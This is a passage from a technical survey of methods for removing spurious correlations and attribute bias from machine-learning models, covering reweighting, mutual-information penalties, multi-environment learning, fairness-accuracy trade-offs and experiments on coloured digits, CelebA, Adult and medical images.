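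They tested this on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the target and sex as the attribute. They removed healthy women from the training data until 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table shows how often each model gave a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it:

| Training method | Data like the training data | Data without the correlation |
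|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The combination did best on data without the correlation. The ordinary network's low score on data like the training data is surprising, since a shortcut should help most there. The averages cover only five runs, and the ordinary network's scores varied widely across runs.

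*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) examines when balancing succeeds. The researchers balance data mostly by discarding examples from the larger groups instead of weighting them. In one experiment, a network had to tell low digits from high ones in images with a strip of red or blue noise at the top. Of the images with one of the colours, 95% belonged to the same class. Two further experiments used the same balancing method but added a complication. In the table, the worst group is the combination of target and attribute with the lowest accuracy.

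| Training data | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy without the correlation | Worst group without the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 94% | 72% | 38% |
| Balanced | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Balanced, with a second shortcut | 77% | 65% | 56% |
| Balanced, with colour dependent on target and attribute | 90% | 67% | 0% |

In the simple case, balancing nearly eliminated the problem, and a classifier could no longer recover the noise colour from the network's last hidden layer. The second shortcut was a green cross whose position was also associated with the label, and balancing on the recorded attribute did not remove that association. In the last experiment, one noise colour appeared only when target and attribute were both 0, so that colour still identified the target with certainty after balancing. So even with overlap and with Y independent of A, features that the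 attribute has influenced can help a model predict Y.

Balancing can also create dependence between the attribute and useful features. Schrouff and colleagues predicted whether readers would find an Amazon review helpful, after adding an artificial marker to common words. Here the text influences the label, whereas in the digit images the label determines the picture. Suppose reviews with one marker are more often helpful for reasons unrelated to their text. Balancing then gives more weight to the unhelpful reviews with that marker, which changes the typical text of reviews with that marker. Useful features of the text that were independent of the marker now depend on it, so a penalty on dependence would remove useful information. For such tasks, Schrouff and colleagues recommend making predictions independent of the attribute in the original, unbalanced data.

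The researchers trained networks to predict blond hair in photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. About half of the women and 7% of the men have blond hair. A network trained on the original data was 79% accurate on balanced test data and 31% accurate on the group where it did worst. Training on a balanced subset of 4,096 images raised these figures to 84% and 67%, and starting from a network already trained on other photographs raised them to 87% and 73%. The researchers suspect that another, unrecorded attribute accounts for some of the remaining difference between groups.

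### Learning from several environments

Reweighting requires the attribute label of every training example. Without those labels, comparing several data sets, called environments, might still reveal a shortcut if the shortcut's correlation with the target differs between them. For example, if colour matches the digit in 95% of one laboratory's images and 80% of another's, while shape relates to the label in the same way in both, then colour is the unstable feature.

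Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, calculate how different the environments have to be. In their main model, a numerical target equals a weighted sum of invariant features plus noise. Each spurious feature equals the target times a factor that can vary between environments, plus its own noise. The spurious features help predict the target within any one environment because the invariant features do not determine it completely. Environment diversity, γ, measures how much the average of a spurious feature can differ between environments when the invariant features are the same.

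If the factors are the same in every environment, γ is zero and all environments have the same distribution. Every set of features then has an equally stable relationship with the target, so comparing environments cannot identify the invariant features, even with unlimited data. Reweighting still works within a single environment because it uses attribute labels, whereas Zhou and colleagues consider a learner that knows only which environment each example came from.

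When γ is above zero, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k)/(m γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions of the input, k the number of invariant dimensions and m the number of environments. Halving the diversity quadruples the number of examples needed. Well below this threshold, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. Well above it, some method's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/γ² and to the inverse of the sample size.

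The theorem requires normally distributed data and environments that differ in every spurious direction. If k of d dimensions are invariant, the second requirement takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 when four of twenty are invariant. Zhou and colleagues' simulations generally use four environments with the same dimensions, so they illustrate the trend without meeting the theorem's conditions. In these simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%.

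Their evidence from images is harder to interpret. On coloured digits, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84% for a method that compares environments. But ordinary training, which ignores environments, improved from 54% to 76%, so most of the gain probably didn't come from comparing environments. In the "high diversity" setting for CelebA and Waterbirds, the shared correlation is reduced to zero, which should make the task easier for any method, however diverse the environments are.

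Zhou and colleagues also argue that removal can be computationally infeasible even when the data contain enough information. They start with a search problem in which the target depends on a hidden combination of a few features among many. An exhaustive search can find the combination from a moderate number of examples, but they assume that no algorithm can find it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They then add one spurious feature whose relation to the target differs between environments. Any polynomial-time method that recovered the invariant combination would also solve the original search problem, contradicting the assumption.

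Zhou and colleagues motivate their assumption with a similar one about planted cliques, which are fully connected groups of points hidden in a random network, but they acknowledge that theirs does not follow from it. They also show that a simpler version of the search problem is easy, because averaging the product of each feature and the target reveals the hidden combination.

Even if the assumption holds, the real signal is hard to find in this construction. Comparing environments easily exposes the spurious feature, but deleting that feature would not make the real signal easier to find. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a worst case. They expect coloured digits, CelebA and Waterbirds to be among the easier problems, because the spurious correlation there comes from a few strongly varying features that simple statistics can reveal.

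## Accuracy on biased data and on balanced data

In the running example, Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that a model that predicts each class at the same rate for both colours can be at most 55% accurate on data like the training data. A balanced test set has a different distribution, so accuracy there can be higher.

The best predictor under exact parity correctly labels all 500 conflicting training images and 5,000 (53%) of the 9,500 aligned ones. Half the images in a balanced test set conflict, so the predictor's accuracy there is the average of 100% and 53%, or about 76%. This assumes that images of a given digit and colour look the same in both data sets and only their proportions differ.

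The same steps work for any conflicting share ε below one half. The predictor errs on a share ½ − ε of all training images. Aligned images make up 1 − ε of the data, so its accuracy on them is 1 − (½ − ε)/(1 − ε) = 1/(2(1 − ε)). Averaging this with 100% gives a balanced accuracy of

(3 + ε/(1 − ε))/4.

No predictor with exact parity in training can do better on balanced data. Let c be how much more often a predictor answers "1" for conflicting ones than for conflicting zeros, and let d be the same difference for aligned images. Its balanced accuracy is ½ + (c + d)/4. Parity in training requires (1 − ε)d = εc, and c cannot exceed 1, which gives the formula. So parity in training does limit accuracy on balanced data, but much less severely:

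| Conflicting share | Ceiling on data like the training data | Ceiling on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 83% |
| 10% | 60% | 78% |
| 5% | 55% | 76% |
| 1% | 51% | 75% |

Relaxing the requirement raises both accuracy ceilings. If prediction rates may differ between groups by 30 percentage points in training, the ceilings at ε = 0.05 are 70% on biased data and 84% on balanced data.

A model that uses only shape exceeds these ceilings because it violates parity in training:

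| Predictor | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on balanced data | Parity gap in training | Parity gap on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the colour | 95% | 50% | 100 points | 100 points |
| Best under exact parity in training | 55% | 76% | 0 | 47 points |
| Uses only shape | 100% | 100% | 90 points | 0 |

Replacing the colour rule with the exact-parity predictor lowers accuracy by 40 points on data like the training data and raises it by 26 points on balanced data. But the exact-parity predictor still relies on colour. In training, it offsets the shortage of ones with A = 0 by labelling many zeros of that colour as ones. Balanced data has no such shortage, so the predictor outputs "1" too often for A = 0 and too rarely for A = 1. A developer who selected models by their parity gap in training would keep this predictor and reject the one that uses only shape.

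### Three sources of bias and a proof of futility

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, argue that researchers often apply removal methods to a problem the methods were not designed for. The early methods were meant to equalize prediction rates across groups. Later work used them to maximize accuracy for every group, sometimes on data like the training data and sometimes on data without the bias.

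To separate these cases, Jones and colleagues divide the input into target features, which the true condition causes, and attribute features, which the attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion itself would be a target feature and the pigmentation of the surrounding skin an attribute feature. They call a data set unbiased if the attribute features add nothing to the prediction of the label once the target features are known. Three kinds of difference between groups can violate this condition:

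- **Presentation:** the same condition looks different, for example because doctors diagnose one group later in the course of a disease.
- **Prevalence:** the condition is more common in one group.
- **Annotation:** people with the same condition receive different labels. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the example of a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and does so less reliably in some languages.

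Jones and colleagues then define two properties of a fair representation, meaning one that is independent of A on the training data. It is effective if an ordinary model's representation would have carried information about A, so that there was something to remove. It is harmless if, on the test data, it keeps all the information about Y that the input contains. They prove that no fair representation can be both when the training and test data have the same distribution:

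1. An ordinary model learns only what helps it predict the label. If its representation contains information about the attribute, that information must have been useful, so the training data are biased.
2. A fair representation depends only on target features. If it loses nothing on the test data, the attribute features had nothing to add, so the test data are unbiased.
3. One distribution cannot be both biased and unbiased.

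They conclude that removing the attribute is futile when the goal is accuracy on data like the training data. Removal can help only if the discarded information would have been misleading at test time.

### Problems in the proof, and a repair

The conclusion is right, but the first two steps do not hold in general. Step 2 relies on a lemma that a model whose output is independent of the attribute cannot use attribute features. The classifiers in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* are a counterexample. They achieve demographic parity by applying a different threshold to each group, so they use the group to make their output independent of it. The exact-parity predictor for coloured digits does the same. The printed proof of the lemma omits the case where a model combines the two kinds of feature so that their associations with the attribute cancel.

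Step 1 can fail when prevalence differs. In the running example, the shape determines the digit, so colour adds nothing once the shape is known, and the data set is unbiased by the definition above. But a representation of only the shape still contains 0.71 bits of information about colour. Removing that information would be effective in the sense defined, even though the data set counts as unbiased.

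A different argument reaches the same conclusion without either step. Suppose a fair representation is harmless on the training distribution. It then contains everything the input reveals about the target Y, so it determines the probability of Y given the input. Because the representation is independent of the protected attribute A, that probability is too. An ordinary model that learns only what it needs would represent nothing beyond that probability, so its representation would already be independent of A and there would be nothing to remove.

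This version also shows that Jones and colleagues are wrong to expect a loss of performance on every biased data set. Suppose a label records whether people are taller than the median for their own sex. Predicting it takes both height and sex, so the data are biased by Jones and colleagues' definition. But the label is equally common among men and women, so a representation that contains only the label is independent of sex and loses no performance.

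The faulty lemma matters most for predictions about other data. Target features keep their relation to the true condition when the bias disappears, so Jones and colleagues are encouraged by their conclusion that fair representations must depend only on these features. They add that independence does not guarantee that a model has found the right target features. The 47-point gap on balanced data shows that independence does not even guarantee that the model has stopped using the attribute.

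They mention one case in which a penalty may not be futile. An ordinary model with too little training data may learn useless attribute features, and a penalty could improve accuracy by discouraging this. They doubt that this exception matters much for large models trained on large data sets.

### Experiments on medical images

The theory does not settle whether removal helps on data without the bias, so Jones and colleagues tested whether the result depends on the source of the bias, which can be presentation, prevalence or annotation. They also tested whether it depends on subgroup separability, which is how easily a classifier can tell a person's group from an image.

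Jones and Glocker used five collections of medical images, with the presence of any disease as the target. The attributes were sex, age (under 60 or not), race (white or not) and skin type (lighter or darker), giving eleven combinations of data set and attribute. For each combination they list the separability, measured as the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

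| Data set | Images | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Retina | 0.64 | 0.81 | – |
| HAM10000 | Skin | 0.72 | 0.80 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | – | – | 0.89 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MIMIC | Chest X-ray | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Jones and colleagues treated the original data as unbiased and created three biased versions of each training set. Each version altered the data for half of the diseased people in one group: women, people aged 60 or over, non-white people or people with darker skin. They blurred these people's images to create presentation bias, deleted the people from the data to create prevalence bias, and labelled them healthy to create annotation bias. They never altered the test images. They then compared an ordinary network with two adversarial methods, that of Kim and colleagues and the one that hides the attribute separately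 within each target class. They ran each method five times on each version, for a total of 660 training runs.

When the training images were also unaltered, removal did not clearly improve accuracy for either group in any of the eleven combinations. This fits the futility result. Accuracy fell most where separability was low. Jones and colleagues suggest that features that only faintly reveal the attribute may be entangled with features of the disease, so that removing one damages the other.

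On biased training data, removing the attribute worked best against presentation bias, where it raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group in the highly separable data sets. It helped little against prevalence or annotation bias, where it often reduced accuracy. The method that hides the attribute within each target class showed the same pattern, even though its criterion does not penalise a perfect predictor when prevalence differs between groups. A conflict between parity and base rates therefore cannot fully explain the losses.

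The effect of removal also varied with separability. Averaged over the three sources of bias, removal helped the disadvantaged group and left the other group's accuracy about the same where separability was high, but substantially harmed both groups where it was low. This association was statistically significant for both groups, but the eleven combinations are not independent, because most of the data sets appear two or three times. The six most separable combinations also all come from the two chest X-ray collections, so some other property of those collections could explain the association.

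An experiment that Jones and Glocker describe supports a role for separability itself. The researchers labelled a quarter of the diseased people in one group as healthy, trained ordinary networks on the result, and tested them on correct labels. Accuracy fell significantly only in data sets with a separability above 0.9, and mainly for the mislabelled group. The explanation starts from the identity

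P(Y|X) = Σₐ P(Y|X, A = a) · P(A = a|X).

If the image reveals the group, the last factor is close to 0 or 1, and the network can learn a separate, corrupted rule for the mislabelled group. When there is little information about the group in the image, the network has to apply one averaged rule to everyone, and the correct labels of the other group outweigh the errors. Ordinary training then does little harm, so removing the attribute can't help much.

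These experiments involve much weaker bias than the running example. Deleting half of the diseased people in a group lowers its base rate from p to p/(2 − p), a fall of at most 17 percentage points, compared with a gap of 90 points between the two colours. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about attributes that almost determine the target. The test sets are also not balanced in the sense used here, since disease may be more common in some of the original groups than in others.

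Jones and colleagues note a practical obstacle to better tests. A proper test needs biased training data and unbiased test data, but anyone who had unbiased data could train on them instead.

### Does the trade-off disappear on ideal data?

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue that accuracy on biased data is a poor measure of a classifier. They mostly study equal opportunity, a weaker form of equalized odds that requires only equal true-positive rates. They prove that if the features distinguish positives from negatives less well in one group, the most accurate classifiers violate equal opportunity on the given data. But they also prove that there is always an ideal distribution on which a fair classifier is the most accurate.

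Their example uses exam scores. Half of each group is qualified, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around these means:

| | Unqualified | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged group | 0 | 4 |
| Unprivileged group, as observed | 1 | 4 |
| Unprivileged group, ideal | 0 | 4 |

The most accurate pass mark for each group is halfway between its two means, which is 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the unprivileged group (the paper prints 1.5, which does not match its own formula). With these pass marks, 2.3% of qualified people fail in the privileged group and 6.7% in the unprivileged group. Lowering the unprivileged group's pass mark to 2 equalises these rates, but it raises the share of unqualified people who pass in that group from 6.7% to 15.9%, and the group's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%. On the ideal distribution, a pass mark of 2 is the most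 accurate, with an error rate of 2.3%.

The weak point is the choice of ideal distribution, which here gives unqualified members of the unprivileged group lower scores than they really have. One could just as well suppose that the exam understates the ability of the qualified members and raise their mean from 4 to 5. The two groups would again be equally easy to classify, but the best pass mark would be 3, and the "fair" pass mark of 2 would have an error rate of 8.0% instead of 2.3%.

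Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ideal distributions are not unique, and propose choosing one close to the observed data. But both of these alternatives are equally close by their measure. Their method excludes the second because it also requires the best classifier on the ideal data to satisfy equal opportunity on the observed data. Since this fairness requirement helps select the ideal distribution, that distribution cannot be evidence that the fair classifier is the right one.

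Their result on collecting more data does not depend on this assumption, because the gain is on real people, whatever the ideal distribution might be. An additional feature makes positives and negatives in a group easier to distinguish whenever it contains information about the target that the existing features lack. In their example, adding a second test on which qualified members of the unprivileged group average 2 and unqualified members average 1 would reduce the error rate under equal opportunity from 9.1% to 7.3%.

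Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, make a stronger case by specifying how the data became biased. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups look promising. Two thirds of the promising applicants would succeed, as would one third of the others, but two thirds of the successful people in group B are missing from the training data. Of 900 promising applicants in that group, 600 would succeed and 300 would fail, but the data contain only 200 of the successes and all 300 failures. The most accurate rule on these data therefore rejects everyone in group B.

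An equal opportunity requirement prevents this. The missing people are a random sample of the successful ones, so their absence does not change any rule's true-positive rate. The correct rule, which accepts promising applicants from both groups, therefore still satisfies the requirement on the biased data. Blum and Stangl prove that training under the requirement recovers this rule if certain inequalities hold. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that the inequalities are also necessary. In this example, they hold as long as group B makes up less than three quarters of the true population.

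Exact removal guarantees demographic parity, but requiring equal acceptance rates would exclude the correct rule here. Of every 1,800 applicants from group B, only 1,200 remain in the data because successful people are missing. The rule accepts 500 of those 1,200, or 42%, compared with 50% in group A. If the successful people had instead stayed in the data with the wrong label, the rule would still accept half of each group and satisfy parity. The right constraint therefore depends on how the bias arose, even when the data are known to be biased.

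The argument also assumes that the two groups have the same true base rate. Blum and Stangl accept that this isn't always realistic, but they point to alleged crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups that offend at similar rates.

Researchers can sometimes observe labels closer to the ideal. *ABCFair* (2024) uses school performance data with both biased and unbiased labels. The researchers trained several fairness methods on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased labels. This is direct evidence that a conventional test can rank methods in the wrong order, though it comes from one data set.

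Without such labels, researchers may still be able to rule out some explanations. *How to be fair?* (2024) derives which data sets biased labelling could produce in a world with equal base rates. Of two data sets it examines, one was unlikely to have arisen this way and the other could have. A real difference in base rates could also have produced the second data set, so this result does not prove that its labels were biased.

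Jones and Glocker generalise this objection under the name "no fair lunch". Any training set can be explained equally well by opposing causal accounts that would require different methods. Every method for reducing bias therefore depends on causal assumptions, and on ethical ones about which influences a model may use. A balanced test set needs the same justification as any other ideal distribution. The justification is easy for coloured digits, because the researchers added the colours themselves. For disease and sex, someone has to argue that a population without the association is the right one to test on.

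### When is a correlation spurious?

The best prediction for a single image can depend on whether the data is biased or balanced. Suppose a smudged digit has a shape that is four times as common among ones as among zeros. In data like the training data, zeros outnumber ones by 19 to 1 among digits with the colour A = 0, so a smudged digit of that colour has an 83% probability of being a zero. On balanced data, the same digit has an 80% probability of being a one. Using the link between colour and digit learned in training therefore improves the prediction on data like the training data but makes it worse on balanced data. The same problem arises with an unclear medical scan when the disease is more common in one sex.

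A correlation is spurious if it comes from the way the data were collected and will not hold where the model is deployed. Makar and colleagues created one by deleting healthy women from a set of chest X-rays. But if physiology makes a disease more common in one sex, the difference will persist among future patients. Jones and colleagues accept that such differences can be legitimate and useful for diagnosis, and leave the decision to an expert in the field.

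Whether a correlation will persist doesn't determine whether a model should use it. In one of Jones and Glocker's examples, race predicts disease because of unequal access to healthcare. That association may well hold for next year's patients, so ignoring it could reduce accuracy, but they treat it as an unfair influence. Removing it would then be an ethical choice made despite a real loss of accuracy. When the annotations are biased, the measured loss may not be real, because the labels used to measure accuracy are themselves wrong.

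Unequal performance between groups also does not show whether a correlation is spurious. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that when groups really differ, even the best possible model usually performs differently across them. If a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, a model that ignores group membership satisfies equalized odds. But the same score then corresponds to a different risk of disease in each group, and using group membership would make the predictions more accurate.

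Biased selection is harder to detect. Pfohl and colleagues find that the best model using both input features and group remains correct for the full population if a person's inclusion in the data depends only on those features or group, but generally not if inclusion also depends on the label. In the running example, inclusion would depend on the label if digits and colours were unrelated in the world and the collector had kept only one in nineteen of the conflicting images. The result would be identical to data from a world in which 95% of images really are aligned, so no test on the collected images alone could distinguish the two.

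## Experiments that strengthen the correlation step by step

Researchers have usually tested bias removal at only a few strengths of bias. Li and colleagues varied the strength from moderate to extreme on coloured digits, photographs of faces and census records to find where each method stops helping. They scored the models on balanced and on conflicting test data, so the upper limits on accuracy for data resembling the training data do not apply directly.

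### What the tested methods do

The experiments cover seven existing methods. Three of them penalise an estimate of mutual information:

- LNL is Kim and colleagues' method of training the features to defeat a second network that predicts the attribute.
- BackMI trains a network to estimate I(Z;A) and adds the estimate to the main network's loss.
- CSAD computes two sets of features, one for predicting the target and one for predicting the attribute, and reduces the mutual information between them.

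The other four work differently:

- EnD pushes the feature vectors of examples with the same attribute value towards right angles, so that these examples no longer cluster together.
- DI leaves the attribute in the features. It trains one shared set of features with a separate classifier for each attribute group, and then combines the classifiers.
- LfF, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains two models at once. The first concentrates on whatever is easy to learn, and the second gives less weight to examples that the first classifies confidently.
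- BCL pulls together the features of examples that share a target but differ in the attribute. It also corrects for how common each target is in each attribute group.

Most of these methods depend on conflicting examples. Under extreme bias, BCL has no pairs to pull together, and each of DI's classifiers receives examples of only one target value. EnD pushes apart images of the same colour, which are also images of the same digit. In LfF, the first model can classify every example by its attribute, so no example stands out for the second model to learn from.

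### Coloured digits and the breaking point

For the digits, Li and colleagues used Kim and colleagues' colouring method, in which a smaller colour variance means a stronger bias. They trained on 50,000 images and tested on 10,000 with random colours. Earlier papers reported results only for variances from 0.02 to 0.05, without explaining the choice. Li and colleagues extended the range down to zero and trained each model 15 times at every variance.

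Above 0.02, LNL, BackMI, EnD and CSAD all clearly outperformed an ordinary classifier. Below 0.02 their accuracy dropped steeply, and at zero every model was close to chance. The breaking point is the largest variance at which a method no longer beats the ordinary classifier:

| Method | Breaking point (colour variance) |
|---|---|
| EnD | 0.012 |
| LNL | 0.009 |
| BackMI | 0.007 |
| CSAD | 0.002 |

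LNL and EnD perform almost equally well under moderate bias, so a test in the usual range would not have revealed the difference between them.

To find these points, Li and colleagues compared the accuracies of each method with those of the ordinary classifier, using a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Their starting hypothesis is that the method is better, and they place the breaking point where the data reject that hypothesis, although they describe it as the point where the two models become indistinguishable. The test would usually not reject the hypothesis for a method that merely equalled the ordinary classifier, so the true points of equality may lie at higher variances. For LNL at a variance of 0.010, for example, the p-value is 0.44, which neither rejects an advantage nor establishes one.

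The p-values are also hard to reconcile with the description. With 15 runs of each model, the only values an exact one-sided test can return between 0.01 and 0.05 are 0.013 and 0.038, but the published table contains many others, such as 0.025, 0.040 and 0.048. The exact breaking points therefore deserve little weight, although the steep decline is visible without any test.

### Faces and census records without conflicting examples

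Li and colleagues then repeated the sweep on CelebA and Adult, using sex as the attribute in both. H(Y|A) is in nats, as in their paper.

| | CelebA | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Blond hair | High income |
| Weakest bias | 162,770 images, H(Y\|A) = 0.36 | 7,076 records, H(Y\|A) = 0.69 |
| Extreme bias | 89,754 images, H(Y\|A) = 0 | 7,076 records, H(Y\|A) = 0 |
| Training sets in between | 16 | 11 |
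| Balanced test set | 720 images | 7,076 records |
| Conflicting test set | 360 images | 3,538 records |
| Training runs per result | 5 | 25 |

In CelebA, the aligned images show women with blond hair and men without it. Deleting all other images produced the extreme version. For Adult, Li and colleagues drew a balanced set and then replaced its conflicting records (high-earning women and low-earning men) with aligned ones, which kept the size constant.

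The two values for the weakest bias are not comparable. In the Adult set, 0.69 means no correlation. The value for CelebA is lower mostly because few people in it have blond hair. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so H(Y) is only 0.42 nats, and knowing a person's sex reduces it by just 0.06 nats. In the original CelebA training set, 45% of the images are conflicting.

At extreme bias, no method clearly improved on the ordinary network. These are the percentages of correct answers:

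| Method | CelebA, balanced | CelebA, conflicting | Adult, balanced | Adult, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.1 | 33.9 | 50.6 | 1.2 |
| LNL | 64.8 | 29.7 | 50.1 | 0.4 |
| DI | 66.8 | 33.9 | 50.6 | 0.7 |
| LfF | 64.4 | 30.5 | 50.3 | 0.8 |
| EnD | 66.5 | 31.3 | 50.6 | 1.2 |
| CSAD | 63.2 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 1.4 |
| BCL | 65.3 | 33.4 | 50.8 | 0.5 |

Random guessing would score 50% in every column. All the models score lower than that on the conflicting examples because they learned to predict the target from sex, which gives the wrong answer there.

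The small differences between methods mean little. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) count only 180 blond men in CelebA's test split, so a balanced test set cannot exceed 720 images. With 360 conflicting images, an accuracy of 34% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The Adult figures are also slightly inconsistent, because BCL's scores on the balanced set and its conflicting half would require 101% accuracy on the other half.

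Li and colleagues also estimated I(Z;A) on the training data. They got 0.55 to 0.57 nats for every method on CelebA and 0.69 on Adult, and conclude that none of the methods removed the attribute. Oddly, their tables also list 0.57 and 0.69 for random guessing, although a random guess carries no information about anyone's sex. These are the highest values I(Z;A) can take, because they match the entropy of sex in the extreme-bias training sets, where about a quarter of the people in CelebA and half of those in Adult are women.

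Even so, the evidence that these networks rely on sex comes from their errors on conflicting examples, not from the estimates. A network that used only hair colour and fitted every training label would also have an I(Z;A) of 0.57.

### Why CelebA and Adult differ

The ordinary network correctly classified a third of the conflicting faces but only about one in eighty of the conflicting census records. The most likely explanation is the one Nam and colleagues gave for coloured digits, that a correlation does the most harm when the attribute is easier to learn than the target.

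Results for other targets in CelebA support this. Li and colleagues trained networks on 23 facial attributes, each time deleting all images that broke the correlation with sex. Accuracy on conflicting images varied enormously:

| Target | Ordinary network on conflicting images |
|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 90% |
| Grey hair | 45% |
| Blond hair | 34% |
| Smiling | 25% |
| Narrow eyes | 8% |
| Big lips | 5% |

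All six targets have an H(Y|A) of zero in training, so bias strength cannot explain the differences between them. Glasses are conspicuous, and a network apparently learns to detect them even when sex would predict the target equally well. Big lips are a subtler feature, so sex is easier for the network to use.

Income is even harder to predict, because a census record does not determine it. But sex seems to be directly available to the networks, since their input has 108 columns, the number a full encoding of Adult produces if it includes sex. A network can then fit the extreme training set perfectly by copying the sex column, and no combination of education, occupation and working hours would fit as well.

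In an experiment on IMDB, a collection of photographs of actors, the target is sex and the attribute is age. Li and colleagues trained on women under 30 and men of 40 or over, then tested on women of 40 or over and men under 30. Age group therefore predicted sex perfectly in training and always pointed to the wrong sex in the test. The ordinary network still scored 60%, while LNL scored 68% and CSAD 70%.

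So a removal method can help under extreme bias even without outside data. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks found age hard to detect because many of the women were in their late twenties and many of the men in their early forties. The age labels are also noisy, so some of the training images may have been conflicting. The proof that exact removal leaves no information about the target still holds, but it does not rule out a partial penalty steering a network away from a hard-to-detect attribute and towards an easier target.

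### What happens as conflicting examples return

For the intermediate CelebA sets, Li and colleagues kept all 89,754 aligned images and added conflicting ones in steps. They added equal numbers of blond men and non-blond women until H(Y|A) reached 0.13. Beyond that point, nearly all of the conflicting images show women, because CelebA has so few blond men.

The breaking point was 0.0204 nats for DI, LfF, CSAD and BCL, 0.0365 for LNL and 0.0642 for EnD. Based on CelebA's counts of hair colour and sex, these values correspond to roughly 280, 550 and 1,110 conflicting images, or 0.3%, 0.6% and 1.2% of the training set. The sweep tested no values between zero and 0.0204, so it cannot rank the four methods that share that breaking point.

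Li and colleagues divide the sweep into three phases:

1. Between extreme bias and the breaking point, the methods hardly reduce I(Z;A). Removing the attribute would cost accuracy in training, and the methods' losses probably give accuracy more weight.
2. Around the breaking point, I(Z;A) begins to fall, because the bound on target information is now high enough to allow some removal without a loss of accuracy.
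3. As the bias weakens further, accuracy approaches its maximum and I(Z;A) falls well below the ordinary network's value. The data now distinguish the target from the attribute, so the two goals no longer compete.

The third phase fits the idea that conflicting examples teach a network to distinguish the target from the attribute. The explanation of the first two phases is less convincing. The bound limits how much information a representation can contain once the attribute has been removed, but below the breaking point the attribute is still present, so the bound hardly restricts the representation. A shortage of conflicting examples could explain the failure more simply, since with 280 such images among 90,000, about nine in ten training batches of 32 contain none.

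Li and colleagues also plot their estimates of I(Z;Y) and I(Z;A) and observe that the bound holds for every method. The bound is a theorem, so a violation would have meant that the estimates were wrong.

They summarise each sweep by the area under its accuracy curve. Dividing by the width of the range turns these areas into average accuracies. The last two rows are for their own method, a filter that removes sex from the input:

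| Method | CelebA, balanced | CelebA, conflicting | Adult, balanced | Adult, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 49% | 68% | 40% |
| Six existing methods | 77–79% | 61–68% | 70–71% | 44–47% |
| Filter without outside data | 83% | 70% | 74% | 49% |
| Filter with outside data | 86–87% | 74% | 79% | 66% |

On Adult, the existing methods gain only two or three points on balanced data, even averaged over the whole range. The Adult scores may be too high for every method. A balanced set of 7,076 records needs 1,769 women with high incomes, and Adult contains exactly 1,769 in its training and test files together, so the balanced training and test sets appear to share these women. None of them are in the extreme-bias training set, so the overlap would not affect the existing methods' scores when they train on that set.

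### A filter trained on outside data

Li and colleagues designed a filter that needs only attribute labels, because labelling outside data for every possible target would be expensive. The filter neutralises the attribute in each image, and anyone can then use the filtered images to train an ordinary classifier for any target.

The filter consists of an encoder, which compresses an image x into features z, and a decoder, which produces an image from z and an attribute value. Given the true value a, the decoder should reproduce the original. Given a neutral value a′, it produces the filtered image. For digits, a′ is one fixed colour, and for faces it is an even mixture of male and female. Training combines four losses:

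1. The mutual information loss, L_mi, is an estimate of the information that z contains about the attribute. Reducing it forces the decoder to take the attribute from its second input.
2. The prediction loss, L_pred, uses another network that predicts the attribute from an image. The loss is low when this network predicts a from the reproduced image and a′ from the filtered one.
3. The reconstruction loss, L_rec, is the average absolute difference between the original and the reproduced image. It keeps the encoder from discarding everything else along with the attribute.
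4. The adversarial loss, L_adv, comes from a critic network that learns to tell filtered images from originals. The filter learns to make this difficult, so that filtered images remain realistic.

The total is

L = L_adv + λ_mi L_mi + λ_pred L_pred + λ_rec L_rec,

with weights of 50, 50 and 100 for faces. The helper networks and the filter take turns updating. Li and colleagues then freeze the filter, apply it to the biased training set and train an ordinary classifier on the result.

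For CelebA, they added one of two outside sources to the extreme-bias images when training the filter. These were FFHQ, another collection of face photographs, and an equal number of computer-generated faces. For Adult, they used the balanced training set without the income labels. The results under extreme bias were:

| Training method | CelebA, balanced | CelebA, conflicting | Adult, balanced | Adult, conflicting |
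|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.1% | 33.9% | 50.6% | 1.2% |
| Filter without outside data | 66.3% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 0.6% |
| Filter with outside data | 71–72% | 47–48% | 74.9% | 57.6% |

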